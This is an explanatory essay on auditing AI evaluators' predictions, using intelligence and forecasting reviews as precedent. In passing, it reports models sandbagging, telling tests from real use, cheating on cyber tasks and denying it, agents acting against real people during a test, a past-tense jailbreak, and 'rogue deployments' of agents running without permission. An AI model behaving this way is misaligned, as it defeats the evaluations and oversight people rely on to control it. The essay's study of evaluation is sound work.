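# Track-record audits for AI safety institutes and evaluators: lessons from intelligence and pandemic reviews

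## What AI evaluators predict, and what a track-record audit is

An AI evaluator is a public institute or private body that tests AI models, or reviews what a developer has written about their risks, and reports what it finds. Governments and companies use the findings when deciding whether to release a model, what safeguards to add and what rules to write. A track-record audit checks an evaluator's past predictions, including the correct ones, against what later happened.

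Evaluators of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) are young, and the oldest state institute dates only from November 2023. Official inquiries have already examined the work and predictions of two older kinds of adviser: intelligence agencies, which estimate what foreign governments can and will do, and the scientists who advise governments during pandemics. Those inquiries are natural places to look for precedents.

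### The evaluators and their clients

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded as the AI Safety Institute, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology with more than 100 technical staff. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, though it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It does not write binding rules either. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it does not want to mandate requirements and offers expertise that could later inform formal standards.

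Its advice nevertheless reaches the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. On 29 November 2026 its director, Henry de Zoete, and research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to him about the safety of increasingly automated AI development. The Prime Minister's Office published the four-page letter (AI Security Institute, 2026) on 30 November. The same day, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than human control, and called for a G20 agreement in 2027, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

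The American counterpart has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. In June 2025 the Secretary of Commerce re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 it had become NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. NIST lists the work done under all three names together, and an auditor would have to do the same.

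CAISI's job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of AI abilities that may threaten national security. NIST directs it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign adversaries' AI systems, including for backdoors, and represents the United States abroad in opposing regulation of American technology that the government considers burdensome.

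Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries, including France and Japan, that have set up bodies on AISI's model. The institutes cooperate through a network that first met in San Francisco in 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. Private evaluators work alongside them. METR, a Californian non-profit, is best known for measuring the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. Apollo Research, which began in London, tests whether models deceive the people who oversee them.

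Important release decisions rest partly on such tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because testing before release could not rule out that the models would help a novice build a biological weapon. In the United States, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 that cover testing before and after release (Digital Policy Alert, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*). A separate memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, makes evaluation part of procurement. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not published the text when CBS News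 reported on it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders could not tell what tests the framework calls for.

### Measurements, forecasts, conditional claims and verdicts

Evaluators make four kinds of statements to these clients, and some are much easier to disprove than others.

A measurement reports what a model did in a test. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two recent open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports measurements from the UK and US institutes' joint testing of a single model. One of their tests, ExploitBench, gives the model a known software vulnerability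 and measures whether it can build a working attack from it.

Bengio and colleagues make two forecasts. They expect sustained investment to bring further gains in AI capability through 2030, and they expect that general-purpose AI will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks. The first forecast has a date but no quantity, so almost any improvement would satisfy it. The second has neither. Press coverage tends to loosen the wording further. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) covers the Prime Minister's November warning, and no outcome could contradict its headline, because "could" allows for either result and "soon" has no end date.

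An audit also needs to separate forecasts from scenarios, which describe what would happen if stated assumptions held, without any claim that they will. The *International AI Safety Report* contains four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), ranging from stagnation to accelerating progress. They cannot all come true, and an audit should not count those that don't as errors.

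A conditional claim has the form "if this, then that". For example, the cost of training the leading models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and Bengio and colleagues write that if this continues, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. An auditor can score this claim only if costs keep rising at that rate. If they level off, the claim is untested rather than false.

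Claims about safeguards work the same way, with more at stake. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people. It then paused its riskiest tests, tightened the agents' internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. AISI later announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of the work. Resuming makes sense only if agents will keep to their tasks under the new controls, so AISI was in effect claiming that they will. A repeat of the incident would count against that claim if the controls were in place, but not if somebody had switched the monitoring off.

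A verdict sums up the evidence in a judgement of risk. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues considered scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and concluded that "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks". AISI's letter of November is gloomier. According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, De Zoete and Burnikell told the Prime Minister that nobody knows how to make a model consistently act as its developers intend, and that no reliable evidence shows current techniques can keep more capable systems safe. The verdicts are compatible, since the first concerns what systems could do by the end of 2025 and the second concerns methods for controlling their successors. An audit would misread them if it treated them as contradictory claims about loss of control.

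An audit of predictions should include measurements and verdicts as well as forecasts and conditional claims, because people commission tests to learn what to expect. A minister who reads that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months will conclude that a hacking ability that appears in a closed model in January will be free to download between May and August, which is a fairly exact prediction. The February verdict on loss of control likewise implies that no system of that generation would irrecoverably escape control, however widely people used it. The agent incidents of 2026 are relevant to that prediction, although an agent that exceeds its task for some hours has not escaped control under the definition used for that verdict.

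The implied prediction is often less certain than the statement it comes from. In the Kimi K3 assessment, NIST gives 95% confidence intervals for the ExploitBench scores. These intervals cover chance variation in the scores, but not the gap between building an attack on a supplied vulnerability and breaking into a defended network. Evaluators are trying to narrow that gap with studies of "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a would-be attacker could do without it. NIST is taking public comments on draft practices for such studies until February 2027.

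### What the audit checks

In AI policy, the word "audit" already has another meaning. Bengio and colleagues define it as a formal review of a model's performance and effects, or of an organisation's compliance with standards. A track-record audit examines the evaluator rather than the model. Testing a model can establish that it writes working attacks, but not whether the institute that ran the test is usually right about what attackers will do next.

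A track-record audit also differs from a post-mortem, which examines how a single failure happened. AISI's response to its August incident was a post-mortem, and it was useful because it led to specific repairs. But because a post-mortem starts from a known bad outcome, it doesn't show how many other tests the institute rightly judged safe, or how often it took precautions against dangers that never appeared. Without those numbers, nobody can say whether the institute's failure rate is high or low.

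Auditing predictions is harder than auditing accounts in two ways. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with existing invoices and bank records, and they follow accounting standards that the company knew beforehand. An auditor of predictions has to wait for events, some of which will never show clearly whether the prediction was correct, and has to decide what counts as a correct prediction, preferably before anyone knows the result.

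Suppose an institute examines twenty new models and estimates a 10% chance for each that criminals will use it in a serious attack within a year. If criminals use two of the twenty this way, the institute's forecasts were well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities matched how often the events occurred. But twenty cases are weak evidence for praising or blaming the institute. Even if the cases were independent and 10% were the right figure for each, about one such batch in eight would contain no attacks.

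Discrimination is the ability to separate events that happen from those that do not. The same institute showed none, because it gave every model the same probability, so its advice did not help in deciding which two to hold back. A rival that gave those two models 60% and the other eighteen 40% would have discriminated perfectly, though its probabilities would still have been far too high. Discrimination matters most when a government is choosing which models to restrict, while calibration matters more when it is deciding how much to spend on defences overall.

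Either score means little without a baseline, a simple forecast that takes no expertise to make, usually "no change". For the gap between open and closed models in cyber ability, a no-change forecast made in 2025 would have been six to ten months. The gap was later measured at four to seven months, so someone who had predicted a narrowing would have beaten the baseline. A prediction of continued progress in AI would only have matched a baseline, because anyone could have made it.

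Hindsight bias and outcome bias distort reviews of this kind, even when reviewers know about them. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more foreseeable than it was, once it is known. A reviewer who knows that an agent attacked a real network will find signs of it in the old test logs and will struggle to imagine reading those logs without that knowledge. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the people who made it could have known. If two companies each release a model despite a well-founded warning of a one-in-five chance of disaster, they have made the same decision, even if only one of the releases ends in disaster.

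### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues find that evaluators' tests do not reliably predict how AI systems behave in use, which strengthens the case for auditing evaluators. They call this problem the "evaluation gap" and trace it to three causes.

Many tests do not measure the ability they are named for. For instance, a model can answer multiple-choice questions correctly by using shortcuts that would fail elsewhere, which inflates its score. Tests can also understate ability. In experiments, models have performed worse under evaluation than in other settings, which is known as sandbagging. Some dangerous abilities are hard to test at all because a faithful test would require the model to do part of the work of making a weapon.

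Even a sound test can miss problems that appear once people use the model. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models trained to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable originals, so an evaluator relying on the scores would not have predicted the difference. Another study, of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, found that models with strong test results gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

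Testers cannot think of everything. For example, rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to get around a model's safety training. Finding no danger is therefore weak evidence that none exists, especially when the testers had little time or limited access. The results of red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, also depend on who the testers are, what instructions they have and how many attempts they make.

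Evaluators can overestimate or underestimate what a system can do. Bengio and colleagues observe that benchmark results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, while a model that can tell a test from real use may conceal a dangerous ability until after release. An audit that looked only for missed dangers would not catch the overestimates.

The problem appears to be growing. Bengio and colleagues report that between their first review, in January 2025, and their second, it became more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. In July 2026 AISI published results on whether five frontier models cheat on cyber tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five did, and that most did not admit it when questioned. Cheating makes even simple measurements less reliable,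 because a model recorded as solving a task may have found a way around it. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with contributors from 13 countries, calls such behaviour a major challenge to safety testing in practice. It adds that developers increasingly use AI systems to run safety evaluations, which makes the evaluations harder for people to check.

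An audit could measure the gap for a given evaluator and kind of claim, but only with good records of what happened after release, and these are scarce. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues write that little is known about whether current safety practices work because incident reporting and monitoring are lacking. They also find no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

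## Reviewing failures or reviewing the whole record

Official inquiries into advice usually follow a serious failure, such as an agency missing an attack or warning of weapons that did not exist. An inquiry of this kind can explain why the agency failed in that case, but it doesn't show how often the agency fails.

Suppose an intelligence agency makes 200 forecasts and gives each event a 90% chance. If the agency is calibrated, about 20 of the events will not happen. A rival also makes 200 forecasts at 90%, but 60 of its events do not happen, so events it rates at 90% happen only 70% of the time. Anyone who sees both full records can tell the agencies apart, because a calibrated agency would almost never have 60 misses by chance.

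A reviewer who sees only a handful of wrong forecasts from each agency will probably conclude that both are overconfident, because in every case the agency was 90% sure and wrong. Even a complete set of errors is little use without the total number of forecasts. A good agency that made 200 forecasts would be expected to make about 20 errors, and so would a bad one that made 67.

Reviewing only failures makes causes as hard to identify as error rates. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who wrote a post-mortem for the CIA on the fall of the Shah of Iran, calls this problem "searching on the dependent variable". If reviewers find that analysts agreed too readily before a failure, they also need to know whether the analysts agreed less readily before their successes. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, Jervis (2010) suspects that they did not.

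A selective list of past judgements can support almost any verdict. In August 1969 Senator Thomas Dodd recited a series of American intelligence failures, including being surprised by Sputnik, the first satellite. Abbot Smith, a senior official in the CIA office that produced national estimates, replied that his office had estimated in March 1957 that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite by the end of that year. Sputnik was launched in October. Smith (1969), in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, conceded several of Dodd's other examples. He thought a hostile critic could always compile a long list of errors, and a friendly one a massive collection of correct judgements.

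### The Iraq estimate and its reviews

In September 2002 several US senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint written judgement of the country's intelligence agencies, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Such estimates typically take three to six months, but officials started this one by 12 September and the agency heads approved it on 1 October, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). To save time, the drafters borrowed language from existing papers and did not use a panel of outside experts. Two of the estimate's main judgements were that Iraq "has chemical and biological weapons" and that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003, searchers found neither stockpiles nor an active nuclear programme.

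The Senate committee's staff spent a year comparing the estimate with the intelligence behind it, and interviewed more than 200 people. The committee had first planned to check the estimate's accuracy against post-war findings as well, but it left that to a second phase. Its 2004 report therefore addresses the narrower question of whether the evidence available in 2002 justified what the agencies wrote.

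The committee concluded that it mostly did not. Analysts had presented their judgments as facts. Because they shared a presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes, which the committee called "group think", they took ambiguous evidence as proof. The committee also blamed poor management, poor information sharing and too little intelligence collection, but found no evidence that political pressure had caused the exaggeration. It wanted analysts to tell policymakers plainly about the limits of their knowledge. Earlier inquiries, including two in 1998, had already identified many of these weaknesses.

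President Bush appointed a separate commission under Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator. In March 2005 it told him that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. In the same passage, which Drumheller and Monaghan quote, the commission blamed a failure to collect good information, serious errors in analysing it, and a failure to make clear how much of the analysis rested on assumptions. The commission found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence, but Peterson writes in *Intelligence and the Invasion of Iraq* that it found the president's daily briefs more alarmist and less nuanced than the estimate. It made 74 recommendations, many of them meant to strengthen the new Director of National Intelligence.

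In July 2004, a British committee led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, criticised the Secret Intelligence Service for checking its human sources poorly. It also found that the government's public dossier of September 2002 had relied on the intelligence more heavily than was justified. Butler's committee recommended that any future publication of this kind clearly state the limits of the intelligence, and that the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes Britain's assessments, be someone senior enough to resist ministers.

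Jervis thinks that in much of the American and British reviews, the reviewers reasoned backwards, inferring from the wrong answers that the methods must have been bad. He is hardest on the Senate committee, which in his view almost always equated reasonable inferences with those that proved correct. He finds it implausible that anyone would have written the same reviews if Iraq had turned out to have the weapons. Jervis (2017) returned to the point in *The mother of all post-mortems*, after the Chilcot inquiry, a later British investigation of the whole war. He argues that if Iraq had had active programmes, few people would have noticed that the agencies had been too certain or had left their assumptions unexamined.

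The reviews still have considerable merit. Reviewers don't need to know what was in Iraq's warehouses to judge whether a set of reports justifies saying that Iraq "has" weapons. The Senate Intelligence Committee accepted that analysts could reasonably have concluded that Iraq "may have" kept old chemical and biological weapons, but objected to the estimate's certainty. It also judged the estimate's claims about ballistic missiles reasonable. Butler's committee and the Silberman-Robb commission both looked at Libya too, where the agencies had done better, and this gave them some basis for comparison.

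Jervis agrees with the reviewers that the agencies were too certain and failed to consider other explanations for Iraq's behaviour. In his analogy, the evidence was good enough to find against Saddam Hussein in a civil suit but not to convict him in a criminal trial. He differs from the reviewers in believing that better analysis would have reached the same basic conclusion with less certainty. If he is right, reforms to the way analysts work will prevent fewer failures than the reviews imply.

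Jervis also shows how comparisons can test an explanation that a single failure seems to prove, such as the common belief that analysts exaggerated Iraq's weapons because the White House wanted them to. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war apparently believed in the weapons too, and American agencies resisted strong pressure to report that Iraq was working with al-Qaeda. These comparisons make political influence an unlikely main cause, though they don't rule it out, and Jervis thinks the atmosphere discouraged critical analysis.

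### Hindsight and outcome bias

The Senate staff knew that hindsight could mislead them, so they tried to disregard post-war discoveries until they had finished analysing the pre-war material. Psychological experiments suggest that this is very hard.

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who were not told the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, compared with about 57% among those told that the British had won. Another group, told that the Gurkhas had won, gave a Gurkha victory about a 38% chance, compared with 21% among people who were not told the result. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but knowing it still raised their estimates.

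Memory shifts in the same direction. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) cites Philip Tetlock's research on political experts, who remembered their forecasts as about 10 to 15 percentage points closer to what had happened than they were. An expert who had given an event 60% might remember 70% if it occurred and 50% if it did not. Interviews, on which all three Iraq reviews relied, are therefore a poor substitute for what people wrote at the time.

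Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published five experiments on outcome bias in 1988. In one case, students read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition whose doctor decided to operate, although 8% of patients die from the operation. In some versions the operation succeeded, and in others the man died. The students had all the information the doctor had, yet they rated the decision as better when the patient lived. Most of those asked agreed that the outcome should not count, but it affected their ratings anyway.

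Resolving to be fair is thus weak protection against hindsight. It is better to give the old file to reviewers who don't know how the case ended, or to mix it with files from similar cases that ended well and ask reviewers which ones contain serious faults. Nobody could have done this for Iraq in 2004, because everyone knew the answer, but it is much more practical for the logs of an obscure test of an AI model.

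### The post-mortems of 1973 to 1975

American intelligence agencies have also tried reviewing themselves. In November 1973, after Egypt and Syria surprised them by attacking Israel, the staff of the Director of Central Intelligence (then head of all the agencies) set up a programme of post-mortems. Its reviewers were to have experience of intelligence work but no part in the work under review. Richard Shryock, who bore much of the responsibility for the programme, describes it in *The Intelligence Community Post-Mortem Program, 1973-1975* (Shryock, 1977). He wrote largely from memory and with evident affection for the programme, but he acknowledges its troubles.

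The programme produced seven reports in under two years, most of them because the Director asked why something had surprised him. Senior officials asked for only one paper on a success, and it did not count as a post-mortem. Even among failures, the selection was haphazard. Nobody requested a post-mortem on the Portuguese coup of 1974, and Shryock suggests that the agencies were not embarrassed enough by it.

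The report on the 1973 war is the best known. The reviewers read everything the agencies had published on the subject from May to early October, along with thousands of raw reports, and found plenty of evidence that an attack was coming. Analysts had set it aside because of a plausible argument that the Arab states' leaders were rational and so would not start a war they would lose. Shryock describes similar reasoning in the post-mortem on Cyprus, where analysts had doubted that the Greek ruler would risk a war with Turkey by backing a coup. Two failures with the same flaw suggest a good hypothesis about how analysts go wrong. But the reviewers did not count how often this reasoning had been right, and it may well have been right most of the time.

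The programme ended in the autumn of 1975. Its main sponsors had left, and many officers had come to see it as self-flagellation. Shryock thinks it would have survived these problems without the House of Representatives' investigation of the agencies that year. The Pike Committee, which ran the investigation, obtained post-mortems under threat of subpoena and used them, in his view, to condemn the agencies rather than understand them. President Ford then refused to let Congress release classified material from the report on the 1973 war, and the dispute became a constitutional confrontation. Critics can easily use a collection of reports that covers only failures. Shryock advised anyone reviving the programme to pay more attention to successes, keep the reports mainly for the agencies' own use, and sometimes review all the work on one country over several years.

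### Early attempts to score estimates

Two decades before, the CIA's Office of National Estimates, headed by Sherman Kent, had tried to review nearly everything. Between 1955 and about 1962, the agencies wrote roughly 150 "validity studies", which compared old estimates with later events and covered most of the estimates of those years, whether or not anything had gone wrong. The reviewers classed judgements as valid, flawed or impossible to check, and found most of the main conclusions valid. However, they gave no percentages and seem to have had no common standard for validity.

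This breadth had advantages. In 1958 Smith reviewed more than 80 estimates on the Soviet Union and found most of their hundreds of judgements sound. He counted three truly serious errors, including the failure to foresee the 1956 uprisings in eastern Europe. He traced the most important mistakes to a reluctance to believe that the Soviet bloc could change. Investigators looking at each surprise separately might have blamed a missing source or a careless analyst and missed this pattern.

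The studies gradually stopped, and Kent later admitted that he and his colleagues were relieved. Smith had tried to compile an objective batting average for the national estimates and concluded that it was impossible. The estimates written since 1950 contained at least 25,000 judgements. Most were too easy for a high score to mean much, and many others depended on conditions that never arose or facts that nobody ever learned. If a reviewer counted only the important judgements, people would disagree about which those were. Smith added that senior readers tend to judge the whole output by two or three estimates that matter to them.

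These difficulties are real, but they do not all count against scoring. If there are too many judgements to score, reviewers can take a random sample. They can also decide which judgements are important before they learn the outcomes, which prevents them from leaving out the embarrassing ones. Claims that nobody can check remain a problem, and reviewers should report how many there are. Even so, Mandel and Irwin (2021), who have helped to track forecast accuracy in Canada, report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations still do not track theirs.

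### What scores and post-mortems can find

Lehner and his colleagues argue that critical review without measurement often teaches the wrong lessons. They point to professionals who regularly discuss difficult cases and still misjudge their own skill. In one study, doctors who were 80% certain that a patient had pneumonia were right only about 18% of the time. Police interrogators are confident that they can spot liars, but in experiments they do no better than untrained students. If intelligence analysts misjudge their accuracy in the same way, they will see no reason to change their methods, and if they do change them, nobody will know whether their forecasts have improved. This evidence applies most directly to people who review their own work, though outside reviewers are also prone to hindsight bias.

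Lehner and colleagues scored ten published documents to show that measurement is possible. Two were the declassified main judgements of national estimates, and the other eight came from the commercial publishers Jane's and STRATFOR. Few of the forecasts contained numbers, so readers inferred a probability from the wording. For example, one forecast said that outside actors were "not likely" to be a major driver of violence in Iraq, which five readers took to mean between 70% and 85% confidence. Other experts, who had not seen the forecasts, then judged what had happened. One expert judged the Iraq forecast false, and another could not tell.

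The experts could determine the outcomes of 144 forecasts. Readers had assigned a probability of about 80% to 34 of them, and 28 of those (82%) came true. Seven of the 15 forecasts rated at about 60% came true. Overall, the stated confidence differed from the actual frequency by about ten percentage points, and the forecasts were slightly overconfident.

Lehner and his colleagues expected to find an illusion of accuracy, but they write that the result was completely inconsistent with their hypothesis. Measurement could prove them wrong, which is a point in its favour. However, they measured the documents' accuracy without asking the analysts how accurate they believed themselves to be, so the illusion may still exist. Ten documents, mostly commercial, are also weak evidence about government agencies.

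The same authors accept that a score is the wrong tool for understanding a single confident forecast that failed. Shryock's post-mortems include an example of something else a score would miss. In about 1972, analysts wrote in a national estimate that India could explode a nuclear device at almost any time. India did so in May 1974, so a scorer would probably have marked the estimate correct. The post-mortem found that after the estimate appeared, reports on the Indian programme almost stopped and the subject disappeared from intelligence publications, so the explosion still came as a surprise.

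In May 1975 Cambodian forces seized an American merchant ship, the *Mayaguez*. No agency had forecast it, so there was no prediction to score. The reviewers found that intelligence officers did not know which officials were responsible for warning merchant ships. They also found that it took about two and a half hours for anyone to tell the president after the first urgent message reached Washington, partly because duty officers did not want to wake senior people. An organisation can repair specific faults like these without first calculating its error rate.

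A post-mortem is less reliable when it recommends a better way to think. The reviewers of the 1973 war proposed a systematic way to present the views of "devil's advocates", people who argue against the prevailing opinion. A devil's advocate may talk analysts out of wrong conclusions but may also talk them out of correct ones, and reviewing one failure cannot show which happens more often. Finding out requires comparing scored forecasts made with and without the practice.

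### A sampling rule for AI evaluators

An auditor of an AI evaluator should score every claim the evaluator has made or, if there are too many, a random sample drawn before the outcomes are known. The auditor should also investigate every serious failure, but keep those cases out of the score unless they were in the sample anyway.

A small sample can expose a poor record. If an auditor drew 50 forecasts at random from each of the two agencies' 200, the calibrated agency's sample would contain about five errors and the other's about 15. An auditor who treated ten or more errors as a sign of trouble would misjudge either agency less than one time in twenty. Detecting smaller differences requires larger samples. An institute that publishes a few dozen claims a year should have all of them scored.

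Adding the known failures to the sample would make the score misleading. If the auditor found five errors among the calibrated agency's 50 sampled forecasts and then added its other 15 errors, the agency's error rate would rise from 10% to 31% (20 of 65), and it would look almost the same as the bad agency.

But a random sample alone would miss most disasters. If an evaluator makes 1,000 claims and five of them lead to serious harm, a sample of 50 will contain none of the five about three times in four. Serious failures therefore need their own investigation, whether or not they are in the sample. These failures should include damaging false alarms, such as advice that kept a useful model off the market over a danger it did not have.

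The auditor can sort claims by importance and difficulty when the evaluator publishes them, then report each group separately so that easy claims don't inflate the score. For example, "this model will improve on its predecessor" belongs in a different group from "this model cannot help a novice build a weapon". For older reports, whose outcomes people already know, the auditor can list all the claims and pick which ones to check at random.

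The sample also gives investigators a comparison that failure-only inquiries lack. If testers skipped a check before a model caused harm, an investigator can see from the sampled cases how often they skipped the same check and nothing went wrong.

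## Recording predictions so that they can be checked

In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies warned in a national estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, whose board had agreed to the wording, what odds it stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which was much higher than the other man had assumed. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the other board members what they had meant. One had meant odds of 20 to 80 and another 80 to 20, with the rest in between.

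The attack never came, but an auditor can't tell from that how good the estimate was. The outcome seems to favor the member who thought an attack unlikely over the one who thought it very likely, yet both had approved the same sentence. Evaluators can avoid this problem by keeping a prediction log, a dated record that gives each prediction a probability, a deadline and a settlement rule. The settlement rule is a test, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the prediction came true.

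### Official probability scales

Kent and his colleague Max Foster first tried to attach odds to eleven phrases. They decided that neither the evidence nor their readers could support such fine distinctions, and started again with five. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12. They kept "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and ruled out putting adjectives such as "serious" in front of it. Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", objected that he was giving language a bogus precision, and he gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. A survey that Wark published in 1964, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, showed general agreement about "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

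The American and British governments now have official probability scales for their intelligence analysts. The American scale is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The British "yardstick" is in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA).

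| US term | US band | UK term | UK band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
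| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

The American bands share their endpoints, so a 20% chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The British bands have gaps between them, and no term covers a 50% chance. A 40% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. This difference would cause trouble if the UK and US AI institutes, which already publish joint assessments, each used their own country's scale.

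The low end of the probability scale matters more for AI. The American bands stop at 1%, and the lowest British band covers everything from one chance in twenty to one in a million. A government might accept a one-in-a-million chance that a model helps someone start an epidemic, but it is unlikely to accept a one-in-twenty chance.

Analysts can also avoid the scale by stating confidence instead of likelihood. Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence reflects the quality of the evidence and reasoning. For example, an analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. ODNI forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. But Friedman, Baker and colleagues point out in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that the 2017 American assessment of Russian interference in the presidential election explained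 fourteen probability terms and then used none of them in its key judgements. It gave levels of confidence instead, which an auditor cannot score.

A checkable prediction needs more than a correctly used term. Under the British standards (PHIA, 2025), evidence should be able to contradict a judgement, and each judgement should include a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. An AI evaluator's log needs several more fields.

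### What a log entry contains

The claim should describe one event that will either happen or not. "Criminals will use this model and cause serious damage" describes two events, and an auditor would not know how to score the entry if only the first occurred. The probability should be a single number, even if the published advice uses words. For rare disasters, that number may need to be a fraction of a percent.

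The entry should name the model and version, along with any tools the model had during testing. Developers' risk reports, their written arguments about how dangerous their models are, can be imprecise about which models they mean. According to a review by METR (2025), one report by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, considered whether "Opus 4 (and similar future models)" could increase the risk of sabotage. Unless someone defines "similar", nobody can tell which later models the judgement covers.

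The entry for each prediction should list the safeguards it assumes, so that the auditor can mark the prediction void rather than wrong if those safeguards were not in place. But an evaluator could excuse almost any error by listing enough assumptions, so the auditor should also publish the number of void predictions.

A checkable prediction has a deadline, which is the last day on which the event counts, and a settlement rule, which defines the event closely enough for a stranger to decide whether it happened. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, give an invented example based on real intelligence reports. In it, a report expresses "moderate confidence" that a country will be at greater risk of widespread internal violence in the next year, and mentions two groups that might fight. In the checkable version, the question is whether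 the groups will have a lethal confrontation before 1 January 2014. To count, the confrontation must involve at least 100 deaths within a week, confirmed by a major news source, and the question defines who belongs to each group.

Someone other than the forecaster should judge whether a recorded prediction came true. In Stastny and Lehner's study, the administrators of a forecasting system did this using news and intelligence reports, and could refer disputes to outside experts. They could not settle two of the 105 questions. An AI evaluator could name another institute to judge its predictions, and should agree beforehand on what evidence that institute will see.

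Recording the reasons for a prediction allows a later reviewer to distinguish good judgement from luck. American analysts must state the assumptions their argument depends on and, where appropriate, the signs that would change their minds. PHIA tells British analysts to keep a fully referenced copy of each assessment for audit. AI evaluators could keep test logs and records of both failed and successful attempts.

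To record dissent, each forecaster should write down a probability before the group discusses the question. If the board had done this in 1951, its members would have noticed that they disagreed by 60 percentage points. The log can then include both the individual probabilities and the group's.

The last field is the date on which the judgement lapses, which is separate from the deadline that ends the period the forecast covers. An institute might test a model in January and forecast what criminals will do with it by December, but set the judgement to lapse in April, when it expects the developer to add new tools. In April the institute must renew, revise or withdraw its forecast, and the January entry stays in the log for the auditor. A lapse date might have prompted American analysts to re-examine India's nuclear programme before the 1974 test surprised them.

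### Rewriting a METR prediction

In May 2026 the evaluator METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report covered "rogue deployments", in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. In the executive summary, METR expected the "plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially in the coming months".

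This warning is useful but hard to score. "Expect" gives no number, though Kent hoped readers would take it to mean "probably". "Substantially" has no threshold, and "the coming months" have no end. It is also unclear whether the forecast is about the most capable agent at any company or the typical one. Most importantly, a rogue deployment's robustness depends on the company's defences as well as the agents' abilities. If both improve, agents may become more capable while rogue deployments become easier to stop.

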